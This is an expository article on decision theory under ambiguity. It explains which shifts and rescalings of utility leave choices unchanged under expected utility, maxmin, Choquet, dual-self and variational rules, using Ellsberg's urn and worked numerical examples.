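# Which Shifts and Rescalings of Utility Leave Ambiguity-Averse Choices Unchanged

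## What does it mean for a change of utility to leave choices unchanged?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or should choose, when the result of each option depends on facts they do not know. The usual method is to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and then to combine these numbers into a score for each option. The numbers are partly a matter of convention, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. One can often add 100 to all of an agent's utilities, or double them, without changing any of the agent's choices.

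How much utilities can change without affecting choices depends on how the agent combines them. Expected utility, the standard rule, allows a lot of freedom. But it assumes the agent has one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and relies on it completely. People often don't behave as if they had such a distribution, and since the 1960s economists have proposed other rules to describe their behavior. Under those rules, some changes of utility that look harmless do affect choices.

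### States, acts and expected utility

A *state* is a way the world might be, in enough detail to settle the result of every option. Exactly one state is true, and the agent does not know which. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state, and a constant act assigns the same outcome to all of them. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) sets up the framework this way, as does most of the literature. Replacing each outcome with its utility turns an act into a *utility profile*, a list of one utility for each state.

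Suppose a farmer is choosing between two crops and there are two possible states, a dry summer and a wet one. Crop A yields a utility of 2 in a dry summer and 9 in a wet one, so its profile is (2, 9). Crop B yields 6 in both, so its profile is (6, 6). If the farmer maximises expected utility and puts the probability of a dry summer at 0.3, the farmer plants crop A, because its expected utility is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9 and crop B's is 6.

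In general, write f(s) for the utility of act f in state s and p(s) for the probability of that state. The expected utility of f is the sum of p(s) × f(s) over all states, and the agent prefers f to g when the difference between their expected utilities is positive. Now multiply every utility by the same positive number a, and add to every act an amount k(s) that may vary from state to state. The proof that nothing happens to the ranking takes two lines:

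Before: E(f) − E(g) = Σ p(s) [f(s) − g(s)]

After: Σ p(s) [a f(s) + k(s) − a g(s) − k(s)] = a [E(f) − E(g)]

The k(s) terms cancel state by state, and multiplying by a positive a doesn't change the sign of the difference. The proof also covers adding the same constant in every state, because k(s) can be the same number in each. For the farmer, suppose a relief fund adds 5 units of utility in a dry summer, whichever crop is planted. The profiles become (7, 9) and (11, 6), the expected utilities become 8.4 and 7.5, and the gap is still 0.9.

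The payment has to be the same for both crops, since a subsidy for crop B alone could easily change the choice. The proof also doesn't cover two other changes. The first is rescaling utility in only one state. If the farmer's utilities triple in the dry state only, the profiles become (6, 9) and (18, 6), and crop B wins by 9.6 to 8.1. This has the same effect on choice as tripling the weight of the dry state's probability. The second is a nonlinear rescaling. Taking logarithms of the utilities preserves the ranking of outcomes, but the expected values become 1.75 for crop A and 1.79 for crop B, so the farmer switches to crop B.

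Some theorists treat indifference to state-by-state additions as an axiom. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call it "bonus invariance", meaning that adding the same bonus or penalty to every option's payoff in a given state should not change the choice. The slides list it separately from the axiom that covers multiplying all entries by a positive constant or adding one constant to all of them, which makes sense because a rule can satisfy one axiom and fail the other. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe the part of the payoff that no choice can influence as inevitable risk, which is perhaps the most natural way to think of the relief fund. Theorists have compared decision rules by axioms like these since at least Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951).

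In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the probabilities come from the agent's own choices. If she would rather stake a prize on a wet summer than on a dry one, her choice shows that she thinks a wet summer more likely. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) goes through Savage's axioms one at a time. If a person's choices satisfy them all, exactly one probability distribution fits her comparisons, and she behaves as though she maximised expected utility under it. The axioms would therefore fail a test if sensible people made bets that fit no probability distribution.

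### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known test of this kind comes from Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He asked readers to imagine an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. (Ellsberg used black balls where later authors often use blue, and a prize of $100.) Someone draws one ball at random. Suppose a winning bet is worth 10 units of utility and a losing bet is worth 0.

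Most people say they would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The reason they give is that they prefer the bet whose odds they know. Red wins with probability exactly one third, while blue could have any probability from zero to two thirds. "Blue or yellow" wins with probability exactly two thirds, while "red or yellow" could have any probability from one third to one.

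No single distribution fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities an agent gives to the three colours. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the bet on red to the bet on blue must have r > b. If she also prefers the bet on blue or yellow to the bet on red or yellow, she must have b + y > r + y, and so b > r. This argument does not depend on the size of the prize, on how utility grows with money, or on the fact that a third of the balls are red. The choices violate the axiom Savage called the sure-thing principle, by which the payoff in a state where two acts agree should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, where the second pair pays 10 units more than the first.

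Ellsberg put his questions to colleagues and reported their answers, without running a controlled experiment. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, others broke them cheerfully, and a number of people who had felt committed to the axioms found on reflection that they wanted to break them. Savage was in this last group, at least the last time Ellsberg asked him. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern, among business owners, actuaries and executives as well as students. They describe one from 1979 in which Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of red balls between 20 and 50 per cent. The combination of choices that no distribution fits was most common at 33 per cent, close to Ellsberg's figure. The effect also appears outside urn experiments. Ghirardato and colleagues describe a study in which pedestrians in Berkeley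 offered an average of about $41 for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and about $25 for bets with the same $100 prize on the temperature in Istanbul.

Ellsberg called what people dislike here *ambiguity*, by which he meant a quality of the information behind a probability judgement that depends on its amount, reliability and consistency. It is enough here to use the more formal definition that has since become common, in which ambiguity is uncertainty that the agent does not describe by a single probability distribution.

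### The maxmin rule

If one distribution is too few, an obvious remedy is to allow several. What the agent knows about the urn rules out a great many distributions and leaves a whole family: red has probability 1/3, blue has some probability λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The set of distributions that an agent takes into account is her *prior set*. The *maxmin rule* then directs her to work out the expected utility of each act under every distribution in the set, keep the lowest figure, and choose the act whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, with C for the prior set, the value of an act is

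V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) f(s)

Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied the axioms for this rule in 1989, and it is still the usual point of comparison for later ones. If C contains a single distribution, it is just expected utility. Applied to the urn, with all the distributions above in the prior set, it gives these values:

| Bet | Profile (red, blue, yellow) | Worst case in the prior set | Maxmin value |
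|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (10, 0, 0) | any; red always has probability 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Blue | (0, 10, 0) | no blue balls | 0 |
| Blue or yellow | (0, 10, 10) | any; the two together always have probability 2/3 | 6.67 |
| Red or yellow | (10, 0, 10) | 60 blue balls | 3.33 |

Red beats blue by 3.33 to 0, and blue or yellow beats red or yellow by 6.67 to 3.33, which is the usual pattern. The worst case differs between bets. The agent assesses the bet on blue as if the urn held no blue balls, and the bet on red or yellow as if it held 60 blue balls. The two-line proof for expected utility depended on using the same p for both acts, so that anything added to both would cancel. Under maxmin, the agent may use a different distribution for each act, and a change of utility can change which distribution is the worst case.

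A maxmin agent has several sets of probabilities and evaluates each act using the least favourable set. Under an older, cruder rule, the agent considers only the worst outcome an act could bring. Ellsberg pointed out that an agent who followed the older rule would be indifferent within each pair of bets, because all four bets can pay nothing.

An agent with a prior set this wide is so pessimistic that she treats a bet on blue as worthless, but the pattern does not require that much pessimism. Machina and Siniscalchi note that any prior set will produce it if red stays at one third and the probability of blue ranges from below one third to above it. In Ellsberg's own, milder proposal, the agent takes a weighted average of an act's expected utility under her best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the distributions she cannot rule out. If her best estimate is an even split of the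 60 balls and the two components get equal weight, the bet on blue is worth 1.67 and the bet on red or yellow is worth 5. The other two bets keep their values, so both preferences survive. This is also a maxmin rule, with a smaller prior set in which the number of blue balls runs from 15 to 45.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised an objection in 1961 that people still repeat. Suppose you would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on blue or yellow than on red or yellow. Then presumably you would also prefer a coin flip between the two bets you chose to a coin flip between the two you rejected. But whichever colour is drawn, exactly one bet in each pair wins, so both flips give you an even chance of the prize, and you are claiming to prefer one even chance to another.

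A maxmin agent can accept the arithmetic but reject the step marked "presumably". Both coin flips give an even chance of 10 units, worth 5, in every state, so both have the profile (5, 5, 5) and a maxmin value of 5. For her favourites, this equals the average of the separate values, 3.33 and 6.67. For the rejected bets, the average of 0 and 3.33 is only 1.67. The coin flip raises it to 5 because the bet on blue does badly just where the bet on red or yellow does well, so mixing them hedges against the ambiguity. She therefore has no reason to think that two preferences between bets add up to a preference between mixtures of them. She gives up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler retain it only for mixtures with a constant act, which provide no hedge, and call the weaker axiom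 certainty independence. Raiffa's argument therefore does not show that the agent contradicts herself, though anyone who finds the full independence axiom compelling will still object to her giving it up.

### Four changes of utility

The question of which changes leave choices alone comes up for four kinds of change in particular.

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift | The same constant goes on to every outcome in every state | Add 5: the bet on red goes from (10, 0, 0) to (15, 5, 5) |
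| Common rescaling | The same positive number multiplies every utility | Multiply by 3: (10, 0, 0) becomes (30, 0, 0) |
| State-dependent shift | The amount differs between states but is the same for every act | Add 4 if the ball is blue: (10, 0, 0) becomes (10, 4, 0) |
| Hypothesis-specific shift | The constant differs between reward hypotheses or moral theories but is the same for every option | Add 100 under the second of two theories: an option worth (3, 8) becomes (3, 108) |

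Hypothesis-specific shifts apply when an agent is unsure about value itself, whether or not she is also unsure about the facts. She may be undecided between two moral theories, or a learning system may have several candidates for its true reward function (reward hypotheses) and no way to narrow them down. Each option then has one utility per hypothesis, much as an act has one per state, and adding a constant that varies with the hypothesis has the same arithmetical effect as a state-dependent shift. The two shifts differ in interpretation, because ten units in the blue state and ten in the yellow state are amounts of the same thing, whereas it is far from clear that ten units of value according to one moral theory equal ten according to another.

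### Relabelling and substitution

The claim that a choice "survives" a change of utility can mean two different things, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion.

*Relabelling* means describing the same preferences in new units, adjusting the rule's other parameters where necessary to keep the description true. *Substitution* means putting the changed utilities into the rule while holding its other parameters fixed. The agent then faces different stakes with the same attitudes and beliefs, so her choice may change.

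An example from outside the theory of ambiguity shows the difference between a relabelling and a substitution. Suppose an agent wants the best possible chance of reaching at least 5 units of utility. Act A yields 6 units with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while act B yields 2 units for certain. Only A can reach the target, so she takes A. Tripling the utilities makes A yield 18 or nothing and B yield 6. If the tripling is a relabelling, the target also triples, to 15, and she still takes A. If it is a substitution, the target stays at 5, which B now reaches for certain, so she switches to B.

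More generally, a rule takes utilities u and parameters θ and returns a ranking of acts, R(u, θ). For the agent with a target, θ is the number 5; for an expected-utility maximiser, it is her probability distribution; and for a maxmin agent, it is her prior set. Let T be a change of utility. In a relabelling, we look for new parameters θ′ such that R(Tu, θ′) is the same ranking as R(u, θ). In a substitution, we keep θ fixed and compare R(Tu, θ) with R(u, θ).

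Only a substitution can change a choice. Relabelling leaves choices unchanged by definition, and we can treat any invertible change of utility as a relabelling, if necessary by adding a parameter. For example, suppose we apply a state-dependent shift k(s) to the utilities of a maxmin agent. We can describe her old preferences in the new numbers by having the rule subtract k(s) in every state before it finds the lowest expected utility. This description is correct, but we can't infer from it what she would do if she actually received the amounts k(s). Invariance should therefore mean that the ranking stays the same under substitution, with θ held fixed.

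For some rules and some changes of utility, the two coincide because the relabelling requires no adjustment to the rule's other parameters. The two-line proof shows this for expected utility, where the probabilities stay the same under a common shift, a common rescaling or any state-dependent shift. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove a similar but narrower result for maxmin. Provided the agent is not indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine her prior set uniquely and her utilities up to a common shift and a common rescaling. Applying such a shift or rescaling to her utilities therefore leaves the prior set that represents her preferences unchanged. Other ambiguity-averse rules have a parameter that, like the target of 5, is measured in units of utility or has an effect that depends on the level of utility. For these rules, it matters very much whether the parameter is adjusted.

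Context usually shows whether a change is a relabelling or a substitution. An economist who reports results in thousands instead of units is relabelling. A relief fund that pays every farmer 5 units in a dry summer is making a substitution, as is an experimenter who triples the stakes. A substitution is easier to miss when a researcher estimates someone's attitude to ambiguity from bets worth a few units and then uses the estimate to predict choices worth thousands. Her prediction is reliable only to the extent that the rule is invariant to rescaling. Tripling a cash prize triples its utility only for a person whose utility is proportional to money, so a change in behaviour when cash stakes rise is not by itself evidence that the person's choices depend on the scale of utility.

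## Why does maxmin choice survive a common shift and rescaling?

If an agent follows the maxmin rule, her choices at small stakes reliably predict her choices at large ones, provided the stakes are measured in utility. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and she knows only that between 20 and 80 are red. Her prior set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. She can have 4 units of utility for certain, or a bet with the profile (10, 0), which gives her 10 units if a ball drawn at random is red and 0 if it is black. In the bet's worst case, only 20 balls are red and its expected utility is 2, so she takes the certain 4.

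Now triple every utility and add 5. The bet becomes (35, 5), its worst case is still 20 red balls, and its value is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 5 = 11. The sure option rises to 17. She still takes it, and the gap has grown from 2 to 6. In general, for any positive a and any b,

min over p in C of Σ p(s) [a f(s) + b] = a × [min over p in C of Σ p(s) f(s)] + b

Probabilities sum to 1, so adding b to every utility changes an act's expected utility by b under every distribution. Multiplying utilities by a positive number a keeps the distributions in the same order from worst to best. Each act therefore keeps the same worst-case distribution, and every act's minimum expected utility is multiplied by a and shifted by b, so the ranking of acts can't change.

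This proof is complete, but it works only for the maxmin formula. A second proof starts from the axioms behind the rule and traces both invariances to one of them, which many other rules also satisfy.

### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the outcome of an act to be a lottery with known chances, which makes it possible to mix acts. Under the mixture αf + (1 − α)h, the agent gets f's outcome with chance α and h's outcome with chance 1 − α, whichever state is true. The utility profile of the mixture is the weighted average of the two profiles. The axioms concern only the agent's preferences between acts, where f ≻ g means that she prefers f to g:

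- *Weak order.* She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- *Certainty independence.* For all acts f and g, every constant act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.
- *Continuity.* If f ≻ g and g ≻ h, then she prefers some mixture of f and h to g, and prefers g to some other mixture of f and h.
- *Monotonicity.* If f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
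- *Uncertainty aversion.* If she is indifferent between f and g, then any mixture of them is at least as good as f.
- *Non-degeneracy.* She is not indifferent between all acts.

Certainty independence was the new axiom in 1989. The agent with the urn prefers a sure 4 to the bet (10, 0) on red. If she mixes each half and half with a sure 20, she gets a sure 12 and the profile (15, 10), whose maxmin value is 11, so she still prefers the sure option. If she instead mixes each half and half with a bet that pays 10 on black, the sure 4 becomes (2, 7), worth 3, and the bet on red becomes (5, 5), worth 5. Her preference reverses because the bet on black hedges the bet on red, while the sure 4 has no uncertainty to hedge.

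Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) defend the axiom in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper that preceded the article. They suggest that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences. This is a guess about psychology, and it seems a stronger argument that a constant act can't serve as a hedge. But the axiom also covers mixtures that are almost entirely constant. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) includes the objection that such a mixture carries almost no ambiguity, so an agent who preferred one act only because it was less ambiguous might change her mind. Weak certainty independence avoids this objection by keeping the mixing proportion fixed.

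### From the axiom to the invariances

The proof first assigns a value to every act. For constant acts, certainty independence is the same as the full independence axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a utility for each outcome. By continuity and monotonicity, every act is as good as some constant act, and we define its value as the utility of that constant act. Monotonicity also implies that acts with the same utility profile have the same value, so we can write I(φ) for the value of any act with profile φ. If φ is constant at c, then I(φ) = c.

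Rescaling comes next. Choose the utility scale so that some outcome has utility 0, and let a be between 0 and 1. An act with profile φ is exactly as good as a constant worth I(φ). Mix both of them with the zero outcome, giving the zero outcome the weight 1 − a. The profile φ becomes aφ, and the constant becomes a × I(φ). By certainty independence the agent is still indifferent between them, so

I(aφ) = a I(φ)

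The axiom concerns strict preference, but it carries over to indifference because she can compare any two acts. For the bet on red, I(10, 0) = 2, and an even mixture with zero gives I(5, 0) = 1. The same argument covers multipliers above 1 if we start from the larger profile and treat the smaller one as its mixture with zero.

For a common shift, start with an act whose profile is 2φ. By the previous step it is exactly as good as a constant worth 2I(φ). Mix both half and half with a constant worth 2b. The act now has the profile φ + b, and the constant is worth I(φ) + b. She is still indifferent, so

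I(φ + b) = I(φ) + b

Together the two equations give I(aφ + b) = aI(φ) + b for every positive a. If f and g are any two profiles, then

I(af + b) − I(ag + b) = a [I(f) − I(g)]

and the difference keeps its sign. In *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) the two halves of this result have names modelled on attitudes to risk. Constant relative ambiguity aversion covers rescaling and constant absolute ambiguity aversion covers shifts, and certainty independence implies both.

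The shift equation also limits how much errors in measuring utility can change a profile's value. If two profiles differ by at most ε in every state, then by monotonicity their values differ by at most ε. An analyst who knows every utility to within half a unit can therefore trust any predicted preference between two profiles whose calculated values differ by more than one unit.

The argument so far has not used uncertainty aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler need it only to show that the value of an even mixture is at least the average of the separate values, which makes I concave. For each profile there is then a linear function that equals I at that profile and is nowhere below it. Monotonicity of I rules out negative weights on states, the shift equation makes the weights sum to 1, and the rescaling equation makes the function zero at zero, so it has no constant term. The function is therefore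 an expected utility, with the weights as probabilities. The prior set consists of these probability distributions for all profiles and the mixtures between them, and I(φ) is the lowest expected utility over that set.

### What her choices reveal

Because the prior set is unique, an agent's choices can settle a disagreement about it. Suppose one analyst thinks the agent's prior set gives red a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and another thinks it is between 0.3 and 0.8. The first calculates that she values the bet (10, 0) at 2, and the second that she values it at 3. If she is offered the bet or a sure 2.5, the first predicts that she will take the sure option and the second that she will take the bet, so her choice proves at least one of them wrong. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that some act separates any two different prior sets in this way. They count only closed and convex sets, since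 an agent who considers just the two extreme distributions, 0.2 and 0.8, makes the same choices as one who considers everything between them.

The freedom to shift and rescale her utilities doesn't affect the prior set, as one can see for a bet that pays a better outcome x if an event happens and a worse outcome y if it doesn't. The agent behaves as if the event had a single weight, which we can calculate as

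weight = (value of the bet − utility of y) / (utility of x − utility of y)

For the bet on red, this is (2 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.2 in the original units and (11 − 5)/(35 − 5) = 0.2 in the new ones. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that, for a preference that satisfies the axioms other than uncertainty aversion, the whole function I stays the same however one normalises utility. Relabelling and substitution therefore coincide under these axioms. The result also means that, if two people have the same tastes, one can compare the sizes of their prior sets without first putting their utilities on the same scale. Ghirardato and colleagues use this comparison to say which of the two perceives more ambiguity.

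The converse also holds for a general class of preferences. In *Certainty Independence and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) show that utility can be completely separated from the rest of the representation only if the preferences satisfy certainty independence. They call the axiom "mild but not completely innocuous". Economists routinely assume that an agent's tastes stay constant while new information changes her beliefs. If her choices violate the axiom, economists can't fully separate her tastes from her beliefs, and have to fix a utility scale before saying what else her choices reveal.

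### Agents who like ambiguity

The proof of the two invariances doesn't use uncertainty aversion, so they should also hold for agents who like ambiguity, or who like it in some situations and avoid it in others. Ghirardato and colleagues call preferences that satisfy the other five axioms *invariant biseparable*. They show that three well-known rules in this class differ only in the agent's attitude to an even mixture of two acts she finds equally good. For example, she maximises expected utility if she is always indifferent between the mixture and either act, and follows the maxmin rule if she always finds the mixture at least as good.

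The third rule, *Choquet expected utility*, requires her to be indifferent to mixing whenever the two acts are comonotonic, meaning that no pair of states has one act yielding more utility in the first state than in the second while the other act yields more in the second than in the first. The rule replaces the probability distribution with a *capacity*, which gives each event a weight between 0 and 1 and never gives an event less weight than a smaller event inside it. The weights of red and black need not sum to 1. An act's value is its lowest utility plus the sum of the steps up through its other utility levels, each multiplied by the weight of the event that the act reaches at least that level. If red has a weight of 0.3, the bet (10, 0) is worth 0 + 10 × 0.3 = 3. A common shift changes the lowest utility by the amount of the shift and leaves the steps unchanged, while a common rescaling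 multiplies the lowest utility and every step by the same factor.

*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) covers a family of rules whose capacity may vary with the level of utility. Within that family, every common shift leaves choices unchanged exactly when the capacity is the same at every level.

The class also includes a weighted mixture of the worst and best cases over the prior set, α × min + (1 − α) × max. A common shift or rescaling changes the maximum in the same way as the minimum, so it changes the mixture in that way too. The next table gives the value of the bet on red before and after tripling every utility and adding 5.

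| Rule | Value of (10, 0) | Value of (35, 5) | Choice when the alternative is a sure 4, then a sure 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, red at 0.5 | 5 | 20 | Bet both times |
| Maxmin, red from 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 | 11 | Sure option both times |
| Best case only, same prior set | 8 | 29 | Bet both times |
| Weight 0.7 on the worst case, same prior set | 3.8 | 16.4 | Sure option both times |
| Choquet, weight 0.3 on red | 3 | 14 | Sure option both times |

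Ghirardato and colleagues prove that every rule in the class is a weighted average of the worst-case and best-case expected utility, provided the weight can vary from act to act. The weight must be the same for any two acts whose expected utilities rank the distributions in the prior set in the same order. A common shift or rescaling keeps that order, so it also keeps the weight. An agent who became more pessimistic as the stakes rose would not be following a rule in the class.

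The rule in the fourth row of the table, like Ellsberg's weighted average, is equivalent to maxmin with a smaller set of priors, here those that give red a probability between 0.38 and 0.62. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether she is moderately pessimistic about a wide range or completely pessimistic about a narrow one. In a related result, *The a-MEU Model*, a comment on the work of Ghirardato and colleagues, shows that with finitely many states, a fixed-weight rule satisfies the axioms they proposed for such rules only if the weight is 0 or 1. These results make the weight hard to interpret, but both invariances hold whatever its value.

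A newer formula covers the whole class without a weight that varies from act to act. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, replace the single prior set with a collection of sets. They picture a game between two selves, Optimism and Pessimism. Optimism chooses a set from the collection to make the act's expected utility as high as possible, and Pessimism then chooses a distribution from that set to make it as low as possible:

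value of f = max over sets P of [min over p in P of Σ p(s) f(s)]

A preference satisfies all the axioms except uncertainty aversion exactly when some such formula represents it. This improves on the formula with variable weights, because some ways of varying the weights violate monotonicity.

Suppose one survey of the urn puts the number of red balls between 20 and 30, and another puts it between 70 and 80. For a bet of 10 on red, Optimism chooses the second survey and Pessimism chooses 70 red balls, so the bet is worth 7. For a bet of 10 on black, Optimism chooses the first survey and Pessimism chooses 30 red balls, so that bet is also worth 7. An even mixture of the two bets is worth only 5, because it gives an even chance of 10 whichever ball is drawn. This agent therefore prefers either ambiguous bet to the unambiguous mixture.

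Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion*, look for a rule that excludes such choices without requiring the agent to like every mixture. They are responding to experiments in which people who usually avoid ambiguity sometimes seek it out, and they also doubt that mixing always helps. For example, suppose an urn holds balls of four colours in unknown proportions. One bet pays $105 on red and $95 on green, another pays $95 on red and $105 on green, and both pay nothing on blue or black. Mixing the bets does little to reduce the main uncertainty, which is whether the ball will be either of the two winning colours. Nakamura and Yanagita therefore only require the agent to like a mixture of equally good acts when it removes the ambiguity completely.

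Together with the other five axioms, this condition gives a rule in which the agent calculates the game's value twice, once with each self moving first, and keeps the lower value. If Pessimism moves first on the bet on red, it chooses the first survey, and Optimism then chooses 30 balls, which makes the bet worth 3. The bet is worth 7 when Optimism moves first, so the agent values it at 3. The same holds for the bet on black, so the agent now prefers the mixture, which is worth 5. Nakamura and Yanagita keep certainty independence, and their rule keeps both invariances. For example, if every utility is tripled and then increased by 5, the bet on red is worth 3 × 3 + 5 = 14.

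### Negative multipliers

The multiplier a has had to be positive throughout. Multiplying utilities by −1 reverses the order of the distributions, so an act's best case becomes its worst:

V(−f) = −[max over p in C of Σ p(s) f(s)]

The maxmin agent whose prior set gives red a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 prefers a sure 4 to the bet (10, 0), which she values at 2. After negation, she chooses between a sure loss of 4 and a gamble that loses 10 if the ball is red. The worst case is now a 0.8 probability of red, so she values the gamble at −8 and takes the sure loss. Under expected utility, negation would have reversed the choice. For example, an agent who puts the probability of red at 0.5 values the bet at 5 before negation and takes it over the sure 4. After negation, she values the gamble at −5 and takes the sure loss of 4.

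The maxmin agent picks the sure option both times whenever the sure amount is between 2 and 8. If utility is proportional to money, she would pay at most 2 for the bet, and would want at least 8 to take the other side and pay out 10 on red. At any price in between she would neither buy nor sell, whereas the expected-utility maximiser would buy below 5 and sell above it.

Recording costs instead of benefits also changes the sign of every number, but this is a relabelling, and the rule must change from maximising the lowest expected utility to minimising the highest expected cost. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that this is the minimax loss criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald. The maxmin rule can still be used if the signs of the costs are simply changed back first, since otherwise it would treat costs as utilities and make the agent seek out high costs.

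Some philosophers think that reversing values ought to reverse the ranking of options. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, defends two principles for prospects with known probabilities. Under *Positive Affine Invariance*, the ranking of prospects stays the same if we replace every outcome in a way that preserves the order of the outcomes and the ratios of the differences between them. Under *Negative Affine Anti-Invariance*, the ranking reverses if the replacement preserves those ratios but reverses the order of the outcomes.

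Goodsell points out that these are claims about substitution, which don't follow from the familiar theorem that utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The argument for the first claim is that, in a theory that violated it, something about outcomes other than the ratios of differences in value between them would have to matter, and it is hard to see what that could be. The second claim adds the idea that "better than" and "worse than" depend on those ratios in the same way.

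One argument for the principles is that they settle problems that expected utility leaves open. An example is a prospect that pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is the sum −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 and so on, which does not converge. But the prospect is the same as an even chance of −2 and a copy of itself with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the prospect is better than a sure −1/2, then by the negative principle the copy is worse than a sure 1. An even chance of −2 and the copy is therefore worse than an even chance of −2 and 1, which is worth −1/2. So the prospect is worse than −1/2, which is a contradiction. Assuming that it is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so if it is comparable with −1/2, it must be equally good. The argument also uses the full independence axiom, which a maxmin agent accepts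 for known probabilities but not for ambiguous acts.

When probabilities are known and there are finitely many outcomes, a maxmin agent maximises expected utility and satisfies both principles. If we extend the principles to ambiguous acts, she still satisfies the first but violates the second, negative principle, as the example with the sure 4 shows. The usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour problem also violate it, whatever rule produces them. Negating the utilities of the bet on red, (10, 0, 0), and adding 10 gives (0, 10, 10), the bet on blue or yellow. The same change turns the bet on blue into the bet on red or yellow. Under the negative principle, anyone who prefers red to blue must therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow", but most people have the opposite preference. An argument for extending the negative principle to ambiguity is therefore also an argument against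 these choices. Someone who finds the choices reasonable can reply that a cautious agent deliberately treats good and bad outcomes differently.

An agent can satisfy both extended principles without maximising expected utility. If she gives equal weight to the worst and best cases, negating every utility swaps the two and changes the sign of their average, so it reverses all her preferences. If she knows nothing about the proportions of three colours in an urn, she values a bet of 10 on red, a bet of 10 on blue and a bet of 10 on "red or blue" at 5 each, which no single probability distribution allows.

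## When does rescaling alone change the choice?

Under all the ambiguity-averse rules discussed so far, an agent who turns down a bet with the profile (10, 0) for a sure 4 also turns down (1, 0) for a sure 0.4. That seems rigid. She might prefer to rely on her best estimate of the odds when little is at stake, and worry about errors in it only when the stakes are large. Certainty independence rules this out. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, weakened the axiom and identified the corresponding rule. Common shifts never change choices under this rule, but a common rescaling can reverse them.

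### The variational rule

A maxmin agent takes some distributions fully into account and ignores the rest. Under the *variational rule* there are degrees in between. Each distribution p has an *ambiguity cost* c(p), which is a number from zero to infinity, and the value of an act is

V(f) = min over p of [Σ p(s) f(s) + c(p)]

The minimum now runs over all distributions, but one with a high value of c seldom gives the lowest total and so has little influence. The cost function c must be zero for at least one distribution and satisfy a technical continuity condition. It must also be convex, so that its value at a mixture of two distributions is no more than the same mixture of its values at each. If c is zero on a prior set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin, which reduces to expected utility when the set contains only one distribution.

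Suppose an agent's best estimate is that half the balls in an urn are red and the rest black. She assigns a penalty of 0 to this red share of 0.5, a penalty of 1 to a share of 0.3, and a penalty of 4 to a share of 0.1. The penalty is linear between these points and infinite everywhere else, so one of the three always gives the minimum. For the bet (10, 0) on red, the sums of expected utility and penalty are 5 + 0, 3 + 1 and 1 + 4. The smallest is 4, so the bet is worth 4 to her and she takes it over a sure 3.5.

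If we add 5 to every utility, all three totals rise by 5, and she chooses the bet, which is worth 9, over the sure option, which is worth 8.5. If we triple every utility instead, the totals are 15 + 0, 9 + 1 and 3 + 4, so the bet is worth 7. The sure option is worth 10.5, so she switches to it.

The result for shifts is general, because probabilities sum to 1:

min over p of [Σ p(s) (f(s) + b) + c(p)] = V(f) + b

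Every act gains the same b, and the ranking stays as it was.

### What the weaker axiom gives up

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, write certainty independence in a form that makes the comparison easy. Let f ≽ g mean that f is at least as good as g. For all acts f and g, all constant acts x and y, and all proportions α and β strictly between 0 and 1:

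*Certainty independence* requires that if αf + (1 − α)x ≽ αg + (1 − α)x, then βf + (1 − β)y ≽ βg + (1 − β)y.

*Weak certainty independence* means that if αf + (1 − α)x ≽ αg + (1 − α)x, then αf + (1 − α)y ≽ αg + (1 − α)y.

The weak axiom differs only in that α replaces β. Mixing an act with a constant multiplies its profile by α and then adds the same amount in every state. Changing the constant but not the proportion changes only the added amount, so it is a common shift. Changing the proportion also rescales the profiles, which the weak axiom doesn't cover.

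The agent in the example satisfies the weak axiom but violates the full one. She prefers a sure 10.5 to the bet (30, 0). If we mix each option with an outcome worth 0, giving that outcome a weight of two thirds, the options become a sure 3.5 and the bet (10, 0), and she prefers the bet. If we replace the outcome worth 0 with one worth 15 at the same weight, every payoff rises by 10 and she still prefers the bet. According to Saito (2013), an agent who satisfies only the weak axiom can eliminate the effects of uncertainty by mixing an act with a constant.

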